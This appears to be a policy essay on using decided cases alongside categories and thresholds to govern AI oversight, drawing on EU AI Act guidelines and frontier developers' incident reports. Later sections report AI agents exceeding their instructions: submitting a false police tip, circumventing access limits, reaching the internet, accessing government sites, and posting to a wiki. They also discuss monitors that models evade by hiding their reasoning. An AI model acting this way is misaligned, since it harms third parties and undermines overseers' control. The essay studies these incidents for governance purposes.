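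The researchers began with 33 "seed" cases, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company sells users' data and asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed the seeds in six online workshops. The experts considered five types of response, including refusing, giving general advice, citing specific laws and asking a follow-up question, and then named the facts that affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operated, what data it collected and whether children played its games.

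GPT-4 then rewrote the seeds by changing one of these facts at a time. In one version of the game company's case, the advertisers collect no data. In another, they collect it independently, and in a third, they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and correct cases that are confusing or make no sense.

An oversight panel could likewise write several versions of a case in which an agent deletes 500 duplicate records, changing one fact at a time. In one version, the records might be on a partner's system. In another, there might be a backup that nobody has tested. The panel would then see which fact changes its answer, which is harder to tell from real cases because they usually differ in several ways at once. The method could also cover disasters too rare to have produced real cases.

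Public ratings would not be enough for this purpose, because an average score doesn't provide a decision or a reason for one. Invented cases also have no aftermath, so a panel that decides a backup makes a deletion safe would never find out if the backup failed.

### The argument for cases and the argument for principles

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo makes the theoretical case for precedents in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. He compares them with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which one model trains another by judging its answers against written principles. A model given the principle "be fair" relies on whatever "fair" meant in its training text, and the developer cannot easily predict how it will apply that meaning to something new. A set of decided cases shows what the developer means by fairness, as case law shows a lawyer what a statute's words mean in practice.

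Like Jonsen, Caputo thinks that cases are not enough without some principle to show which similarities matter. He criticises *Case Repositories* for leaving that choice to experts, because the machine-written variations then cover only the facts the experts thought of. When he wrote, nobody had yet used the method to train a language model. (He has since begun working with the team that developed it.)

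He himself proposes having people choose principles, letting a model write difficult cases about them, and asking people to decide those cases and explain why. If people who started from different principles reach the same answer, that case becomes a fixed point for later ones. This is still an idea, and he says it needs experiments.

Caputo also describes advantages of written principles. A few people can write a short list of principles, while training from individual judgements takes tens of thousands of judgements. The public can also read and debate a short list, which seems hard to do with a library of 40,000 cases. When Anthropic asked about 1,000 people to help write a constitution for its model, they produced 75 principles, and roughly half of the content overlapped with the company's own version.

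Vague rules can also be improved without adding cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to do this: instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes, and repeated rewriting of a rule to make it less ambiguous. Both showed early promise in making models' interpretations of a rule more consistent.

The last advantage of principles is that they are easy to change. In the Xiaohongshu study, Lu and colleagues tested a policy change that consisted of four written exceptions. After the change, a model that had only the written policy was right about 46% of the time, while the voting system was right about 83% of the time. The cases gave better answers because people had already applied the new rules to them, but this required expert moderators to work out which 10,000 of the study's 50,000 posts needed new labels.

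## How can one standard combine categories with worked cases?

A standard can use both written rules and worked cases. The EU AI Act already combines them to a modest extent. Article 6(5) requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission published a draft of these guidelines on 19 May 2026. The chapter on recruitment software lists 20 example systems. Nine are high-risk, six fall outside the Act's recruitment category, and five fall inside it but qualify for an exemption. The draft gives a short reason for most of them. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk because recruiters use the ranking as a main input to their decision, even if they can override it. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt because it plays no part in assessing anyone.

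The same chapter also compares two systems that write job descriptions. One works from a recruiter's list of tasks and necessary qualifications, and it is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. The other is high-risk because it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the post. The European Commission explains in a footnote that qualifications strongly influence who gets the job, and that drafting them from past recruitment patterns can increase the risk of discrimination.

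A company could use this pair much like a precedent. Suppose its software suggests qualifications and a recruiter edits them. That product falls between the two examples, so the pair doesn't settle its classification. But the company and the regulator would know to argue about whether the recruiter sets the qualifications or just accepts the suggestions.

Some of the European Commission's reasons would cause trouble if they were binding. It justifies the exemption for the simpler tool for writing job descriptions partly by its "limited risks", although the draft elsewhere rules out any separate assessment of risk. Another entry, on software that organises CVs, describes the task as narrow and procedural but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks. These slips do little harm in illustrations, but if the entries were binding precedents, later reviewers would have to guess which reason counted.

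The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the examples may carry more weight in practice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, advises that a company whose classification contradicts the guidelines will need to document its reasons. This is similar to a court's duty to explain why a precedent does not apply to the case before it.

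The examples are not exhaustive either. The European Commission plans to keep collecting use cases through a help desk and through regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The draft gives August 2026 as the deadline for setting up the sandboxes, but the European Parliament says countries now have until August 2027.

Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy reports that the European Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The final version had apparently not been published by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the latest developments under the Act.

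### Twenty systems in real use

The Commission's examples describe types of product, while *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes specific AI systems that organisations were using. Fabric is a public repository of 20 such systems, eight of them in health care. For each system, the researchers spent about 45 minutes interviewing someone who worked on it, and together they drew a diagram of the workflow. Each entry also describes the system's task, purpose and risks, and how people and institutions oversee it.

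The researchers expected three patterns of human oversight but found four:

| Level | What determines the final output | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The AI system alone | 4 | A health risk score for a carer |
| Conditionally autonomous | The AI system, unless a check sends the matter to a person | 4 | Sorting insurance claims |
| Human-approved | A person accepts or rejects the output, or changes the input and tries again | 5 | Recommending whether to grant a loan |
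| Human-led | A person, who may use the output in a larger piece of work | 7 | Marking possible problems on a chest X-ray |

They also graded institutional oversight on five levels, from ad hoc practice to regulation. All four autonomous systems were subject to regulation, such as data protection law. So the systems with the least human oversight had the strictest institutional oversight, although data protection law is little help in catching a wrong risk score.

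The level depends on what counts as the "final output". Fabric classifies a mental health triage tool as autonomous because nobody can change its report before the tool issues it. But a health care provider then goes through the report with the patient, so someone who counted the provider's decision as the final output would choose a different level.

Fabric's entries could not serve as precedents as written, because they describe oversight arrangements without giving the reasons for them. In the insurance entry, the AI system automatically rejects a simple claim if it is confident enough that the claim should fail, and an analyst decides the rest. The entry mentions the risk of rejecting legitimate claims and says customers can appeal. But the entry does not give the confidence threshold or the reason for it, so another insurer could copy the arrangement without knowing whether it suited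 its own claims.

Jorgensen and colleagues do not present the entries as good practice. They could not check what the practitioners told them, and they draw no conclusions about how well the oversight works. However, most of the practitioners could not name any best-practice guidance on AI governance. Some wanted to see what other organisations did, so a library that also gave reasons would probably have readers.

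### Three designs

The Commission's guidelines are an example of *illustrated categories*, in which categories assign all the duties and cases only explain them. Under *categories as a floor*, categories set minimum duties, and binding cases settle what the categories mean and when a reviewer must require more. Under *cases first*, decided cases assign the duties and categories only help people find them.

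The designs differ most when a case and a category point to different answers:

| Design | Which prevails | Who settles the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated categories | The category | The regulator or court that interprets it |
| Categories as a floor | Whichever requires more oversight, for the time being | A panel can correct the case or clarify the category, but only the standard's owner can lower the minimum |
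| Cases first | The case | A panel, which can overrule it |

The three approaches differ in how they treat the agent that deleted an engineer's notes, which the company could restore only after the deadline. With illustrated categories, the agent may only have to report such deletions until someone amends the definition of "restorable". With categories as a floor, the panel could rule that an agent must ask before deleting anything a person needs sooner than the company can restore it, and reviewers would have to follow that ruling from then on. The panel could make the same ruling under cases first, but reviewers would have had no rule before the first such case.

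Categories illustrated with examples are the cheapest to run, but Chen and Zhang's results suggest that the examples may achieve little if reviewers are free to ignore them. A standard that puts cases first would adapt best to odd situations, but it would leave a company unsure of its duties until the library contained a case involving a similar product. If an early decision were mistakenly lenient, there would also be no minimum duty to limit the damage.

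Using categories as a floor looks like the best of the three options for an oversight standard, because companies know their minimum duties in advance and a chain of lenient precedents cannot go below them. But because the stricter answer always prevails, approval requests could pile up until people stop reading them, so the owner must be willing to lower a minimum that proves pointless. The panel could also lower the minimum in effect by reading "restorable" more and more broadly. One safeguard against this would be to send the owner every ruling that moves a kind of action into a less demanding category, and give the owner 60 days to object.

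### What goes into a case record

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for using categories as a minimum standard. The best-supported step in the procedure set out here is to record the reason for each decision when making it, since the AEREO team could not reliably reconstruct usable precedents from old files. Chen and Zhang's results give some support to making cases binding, and the training course for ethics consultants gives some support to teaching reviewers with decided examples. The rules for admitting cases, grading their force and retiring them are proposals, based at most on indirect evidence.

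The record below covers the agent that plans to delete 2,000 customer entries. In this example, 1,700 are on its own company's system and 300 are on a partner's.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Must a person approve the deletions first? |
| Facts | All entries are restorable for 30 days. The company can restore its own 1,700 without help and has tested this on a batch of 2,000. Only the partner's staff can restore the other 300. Will outsiders notice the change within 30 days? Company's entries: no. Partner's entries: unknown. |
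| Category and minimum duty | Company's entries: R1, act and notify. Partner's entries: R3, ask every time. |
| Decision | A person must approve the 300 deletions. The agent may make the other 1,700 and report them. |
| Binding reason | Deletions on two companies' systems are separate actions if staff can reverse either one without the other. A person must approve any deletion that the agent's own company cannot reverse alone. |
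| Arguments for the other side | The partner could restore its entries within 30 days, and approval takes staff time. |
| Earlier cases | Follows the case of the 500 duplicates on a company's own system, and the case of the supplier's addresses. Goes beyond 500 because of the restore test. |
| People heard | The company's database team; the partner's data manager. |
| Force | Binding. The panel made the decision, and the standard's owner did not object within 60 days. |
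| Lapses if | The restore period falls below 30 days, or a year passes without a successful restore test. |
| Follow-up | After 30 days, the company reports how many entries anyone had to restore. |

The binding reason defines "action". The ruling counts the deletions as two actions instead of one, which exempts 1,700 of them from approval, so the ruling had to go to the owner. The definition also limits evasion, because a company cannot split a deletion on one system into smaller pieces and call them separate actions.

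In the field for earlier cases, the panel has to acknowledge that it is going well beyond 500 records and give a reason. The restore test is a better reason than similarity to the last approval, and it limits what the panel is approving, so a request to delete 5,000 records would need a new test or a new decision.

A diagram of the workflow would help reviewers get the facts right. In the Fabric interviews, some practitioners realised only halfway through that their system contained more than one model. Someone describing the deletion agent from memory might forget that a second program copies its changes to the partner's system.

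### Who admits a case, and how far it binds

Anyone should be able to submit a case, including the partner company or a customer whose record disappeared. A panel would decide whether to admit it. At least some members should not work for companies that sell or run AI agents, since those companies would otherwise both choose most of the cases and judge them. The panel should reject a case that gives no reason for the decision or leaves out the account of someone the decision affected.

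Relying on volunteers would be slow. Jorgensen and colleagues sent more than 80 invitations over five months, as well as notices to mailing lists, and obtained 20 entries. They recruited mainly through their own networks, so the collection partly reflects whom they knew. An oversight standard could instead require companies to submit every decision their reviewers disagreed on, plus a random sample of routine decisions.

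A newly admitted case would be *provisional*. Other reviewers would have to consider it but could decide differently if they gave a reason. It would become *binding* once the full panel confirmed its reason, and reviewers would then have to follow or distinguish it. Niblett and colleagues' study of building disputes suggests that a panel's first decisions are its oddest. If so, the delay would help, because those decisions are easier to correct before anyone has to follow them.

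The panel could also write matched pairs like the Commission's, changing one fact in a real case to find where the answer changes. In the deletion example, the changed fact might be that the company can restore the partner's entries itself. The panel should label these cases as invented and treat them as provisional, because they have no real outcomes to check.

### Testing reviewers on unseen cases

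A case library is worth the effort only if it changes how people decide. To test this, the panel could decide 40 cases, in a realistic mix of routine and disputed, and keep them out of the library. It would then check whether reviewers who have the library agree with each other and with the panel more often than reviewers who have only the categories.

Forty cases are enough to reveal a large effect but too few to grade individuals. A reviewer who matches the panel on 32 of them scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way:

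1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.12

A reviewer whose true rate is 70% could easily score 80% on one test. Most participants in the consultants' training course did not reach an 80% target even after practice, so requiring this score might disqualify most reviewers. The test results would be more useful for finding bad records. If half the reviewers misapply the same precedent, its reason is probably unclear and the panel should rewrite it. The panel can add the 40 cases to the library after the test, but it then needs new ones for the next test.

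Between tests, software could compare each decision with the library and flag contradictions. Sensible limits for this software could come from the AI Act's exemption for tools that detect departures from past decisions. The European Commission reads the exemption to mean that such a tool may run only after a person has completed the assessment, and that it should explain any discrepancy it flags. The tool may not work out criteria from past decisions and propose a new answer. A reviewer who saw the software's answer first might adopt it, and the library would then record the software's judgement as the reviewer's own.

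### Retiring cases and amending categories

Each record lists the facts that must stay true for its case to remain in force. A company that relies on the case should confirm those facts once a year to catch any changes. If it does not, the case would become provisional again, but it should stay in the library because later decisions may cite it.

Each year, the panel should also look for categories whose definitions no longer fit the decisions in the cases. If reviewers keep requiring approval for "restorable" deletions because people needed the data at once, the owner should add a time limit for restoration to the definition. The panel could then retire most of those cases. If people approve every action of some type and nothing goes wrong, the owner should check that the approvers were reading the requests, then consider lowering the minimum.

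The AI Act has part of this mechanism. The European Commission can add high-risk uses and, under certain conditions, remove them or change the exemption criteria without a full new law. But the draft guidelines do not link the Commission's annual review of the list of high-risk uses to the use cases that officials will collect. A standard that combined categories with cases would need such a link to keep the two from gradually describing different rules.

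## Can worked cases govern frontier AI?

The companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, decide much of its oversight themselves, mostly with categories. A company publishes a framework that defines capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It tests new models against them and takes on extra duties when a model crosses one.

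OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Other developers have also set conditions for halting development when their safeguards are inadequate, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

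These frameworks are taxonomies that sort models by capability, while the AI Act's high-risk tier sorts systems mainly by purpose. A developer may still be unsure which category applies. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on its third level of safeguards before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision in *Claude 4 You*, reasoning that a company that might soon need such safeguards already needs them.

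The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign under the code: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Act separately requires these providers to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Those reports could supply the facts for worked cases.

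Developers are also starting to write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsidered the idea, which comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

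A case library could make safety cases easier to test. If a developer claims that its model cannot reach the internet during training, a reviewer could ask how the developer has ruled out each way that earlier models reached it.

### Two incidents as case records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes things Claude did on real websites. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and explained its new safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The table presents both events in a short version of the case record.

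| | Anthropic's October report | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Claude submitted a form it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw and got round limits on its access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. | A research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents exceeded their instructions, in some instances by accessing government websites without authorisation. |
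| Oversight in place | Real-time monitoring of some high-risk evaluations. For most others, automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards. | A risk framework that mostly dated from 2023, which OpenAI had begun to rewrite in August. |
| Decision | Notify the agencies and turn off live internet access in all internal evaluations. | Pause, then resume training without live internet access and with faster ways to stop a model. |
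| Reason | Anthropic wanted to confirm its security and monitoring measures first. | OpenAI wanted to be confident that it had additional safeguards. |

The entries on earlier oversight come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports OpenAI's reason for the pause.

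### What would a category have required?

One event in Anthropic's report took place on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

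A capability threshold would not have prevented the false tip, because Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models and filling in a web form takes no dangerous capability. A taxonomy of *actions* would have worked better. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a submitted tip is at least "hard to recover", because Anthropic cannot withdraw it without help from the police, so the agent would have had to ask before submitting it. Stopping for approval at every form would have made an automated test on random pages very slow, so Anthropic would probably have had to use copies of the pages, which would also have prevented the false tip.

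OpenAI's thresholds leave a different gap, because the framework's general rule required safeguards before release but not during training, unless OpenAI had classified its research model as Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian rules, applies to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A model that reaches the internet during training might fall under that provision, but only if training counts as internal use.

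### What could the next developer learn?

Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures described in its October report if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It does not rely on clear instructions alone, because people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

The company had already drawn more specific lessons from more serious incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The incidents explain a rule that would otherwise look fussy. A model that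 finds the internet after being told it has none may conclude that what it has found is part of the simulation.

Testers must also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area. Probably no one could have derived either rule from a capability threshold.

The main lesson of OpenAI's pause is about how to stop models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. A developer that copied the design would still need a way to notice trouble, since the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. OpenAI partly meets this need by stopping a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

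The record is less helpful about when to resume. OpenAI promised to restart once it was confident in additional safeguards, and in November it listed several, but a reader cannot tell which were necessary. Suppose another developer finds that a model in training has reached the internet through a faulty tool. The developer disconnects the tool within an hour but has no central way to stop all its jobs. OpenAI's decision might mean that this developer must pause all frontier training until it has built a central way to stop them, or it might not apply because the cause is known and the fault affected only one job. A panel could settle the question only by asking OpenAI which safeguards it had required before restarting.

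A panel would also have to reconcile different companies' decisions. When OpenAI announced an earlier, partial pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two companies' practices may have been more alike than their public statements suggested, but outsiders can't tell without comparable records.

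### Who could collect the records?

According to Uuk, the European Commission has started asking both companies how many incidents happened, where the EU was affected, and how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

The answers would supply many of the facts and decisions for a set of case records and make the two companies easier to compare. The Commission would also need to ask what human oversight was in place and why the company chose its response over a milder or stricter one. It would then have to publish something, since other developers can't learn from answers kept in a regulator's files.

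The Commission can press companies that refuse. In an open letter, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge it to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. But the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to have lawyers write their answers. It might work better if the Commission obtained the facts and a separate panel, with no power to punish, decided what oversight each situation had called for.

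### Few developers and many secrets

Only a few companies develop frontier models, so leaving a company's name out of a record would rarely hide its identity. These companies also have good reasons to withhold facts. For example, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, it gave less detail about each case.

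Sometimes outsiders find an incident first. In September 2026, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki. The agents had used the site as a message board during a research task. OpenAI then confirmed the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Even a company willing to disclose its cases may not know all of them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests before its July disclosure, but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. After Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

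Legal liability also makes developers reluctant to publish their failures. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed US lawsuits over harm from technology and found that courts consider what people knew at the time. If a developer publishes a detailed account of a failure, plaintiffs could use it as evidence after a similar one. The same principle gives other developers a reason to read the library, because once a case is public, they can less easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

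Secrecy is a manageable obstacle because a regulator could hold the full record and publish only a brief reason, as Schaefer and colleagues suggest for research ethics boards. A reason such as "Do not connect a test to the live internet unless a monitor can stop it in real time" exposes no one's weaknesses, although it gives other developers fewer facts to compare. An outside body can evidently see enough to write a case, since Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information, for an independent investigation of the company's four cybersecurity incidents.

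The small number of companies even helps in one respect, because a regulator can question all of them.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

Case libraries record past events, but frontier frameworks mainly concern harms that must never happen, so nobody would want to wait for a precedent. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for the gravest risks at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

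Near misses can partly fill the gap. The police tip did little damage, but an agent that submits forms on random websites could do much more harm on a site for emergency calls or bank transfers. A panel could decide what oversight the agent should have had by considering the sites it might plausibly have reached, not just those it did.

Anthropic researchers have published simulated case studies in which agents alter records or hide a change to computer code. They describe these as "concrete anchor points" for threats that would otherwise be abstract. Anthropic hopes that other developers will measure similar failures. The company also rebuilt one of its real incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because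 the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic admits, however, that its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area. Its models misbehaved under those conditions. People who write thresholds can also fail to foresee what matters. When OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023, many of the dangers were still theoretical.

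Thresholds, like other categories, can still apply before any case exists. A developer can require strict safeguards for any model that could help make a biological weapon, even if the developer doesn't know who would use the model or how. For the worst outcomes, a threshold therefore has to set the minimum safeguards, and cases can only add to them.

### Companies as judges of their own cases

At present each company decides which events count as incidents, what caused them and which response was sufficient. Anthropic's changing account of its incidents shows why this matters. In July, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude had attacked real targets apparently because it took them for part of the simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing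 in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless.

Other developers would have learned from the first explanation to check their network settings. The second also gives them reason to test whether a model will stop when the evidence changes. A library that had made the July account binding would have spread only the narrower lesson, so a company's first account should always be treated as provisional. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but a company facing a more embarrassing correction might not make it.

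Company reviewers can also be too lenient in routine decisions. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, and it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. If later reviewers had treated those dismissals as precedents, they could have loosened the standard. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Writing the standard as thresholds does not solve this problem. OpenAI's framework allows the company's leaders to reject their own advisers' recommendations. The open letter to EU leaders objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

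The EU code's division of responsibilities suggests that whoever owns a risk should not write the case about how the company handled it. People responsible for assurance are better placed to write it, and an outside panel should then confirm or reject their reasoning.

Courts have long refused to let an industry's habits settle what is safe. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, a US appeal court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry did not use them. Hurwitz and Lu find that complying with a standard almost never settles a case by itself. They expect courts to be especially wary of AI standards, which are appearing before there is much experience of accidents. A library of frontier cases would record some of that experience, but it is unlikely to protect developers from liability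 if every case reflects only what they were already doing.

### How quickly does a precedent go out of date?

Engineers can still learn from a bridge that failed decades ago. Frontier models change much faster. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A year contains 12 / 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, so the time horizon at the time of a year-old case, as a share of today's, is:

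1 / 2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 1 / 10

| Age of the case | Time horizon then, as a share of today's |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 2 years | 1% |

The exact fraction depends on the period. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and now reports up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. If the two figures are comparable, the time horizon doubled every 4.2 months on average, and a year-old case would involve models with about a seventh of today's time horizon.

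Writing up a case takes time too. Anthropic published its report 83 days after the false police tip, and at METR's growth rate, time horizons increase by nearly 70% in that period.

But some old cases still apply when models have longer time horizons. The police tip was a problem because an agent acted on a stranger's website without permission, and that reason also applies to a model that can work for a month. Decisions that allowed something because a model was too weak to do harm become outdated much sooner. So do decisions that relied on a person reading the whole log, because an agent that works ten times as long may leave a log ten times as long. In a sensible library, permissive decisions would therefore lapse with each new generation of models unless the panel renewed them, and restrictive ones would stand until the panel lifted them.

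Decisions that relied on a particular way of monitoring a model may also expire early. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a panel let an agent run unattended because a monitor could read its reasoning, that decision should be reviewed. Anthropic found a related problem when it tested new monitors on its past incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

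Thresholds age better than precedents in one way, because a threshold such as "able to help a novice make a biological weapon" means much the same for any model a developer tests. The duties begin whenever a model reaches that point, whereas a precedent about last year's model does not adjust to newer ones.

The tests behind a threshold become less reliable over time, however. As the title of METR's report indicates, capabilities are getting harder to measure, and a developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold has to guess, as Anthropic did cautiously with Opus 4. The list of dangers also goes out of date. A framework that set duties for dangerous capabilities at release was of limited use when a model reached the internet during research, and OpenAI had to work out new safeguards while training was paused.

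According to Blockport, OpenAI formally reviews its governance framework at least once every 12 months. At METR's rate, time horizons could grow tenfold between reviews. Reviewing the whole framework every 3.6 months would limit that growth to a factor of two, but it would take a lot of staff time. It would take less time to review a threshold only when a new case shows a model causing trouble below it. Under that rule, the police tip and OpenAI's September pause would each have led to a review within weeks.
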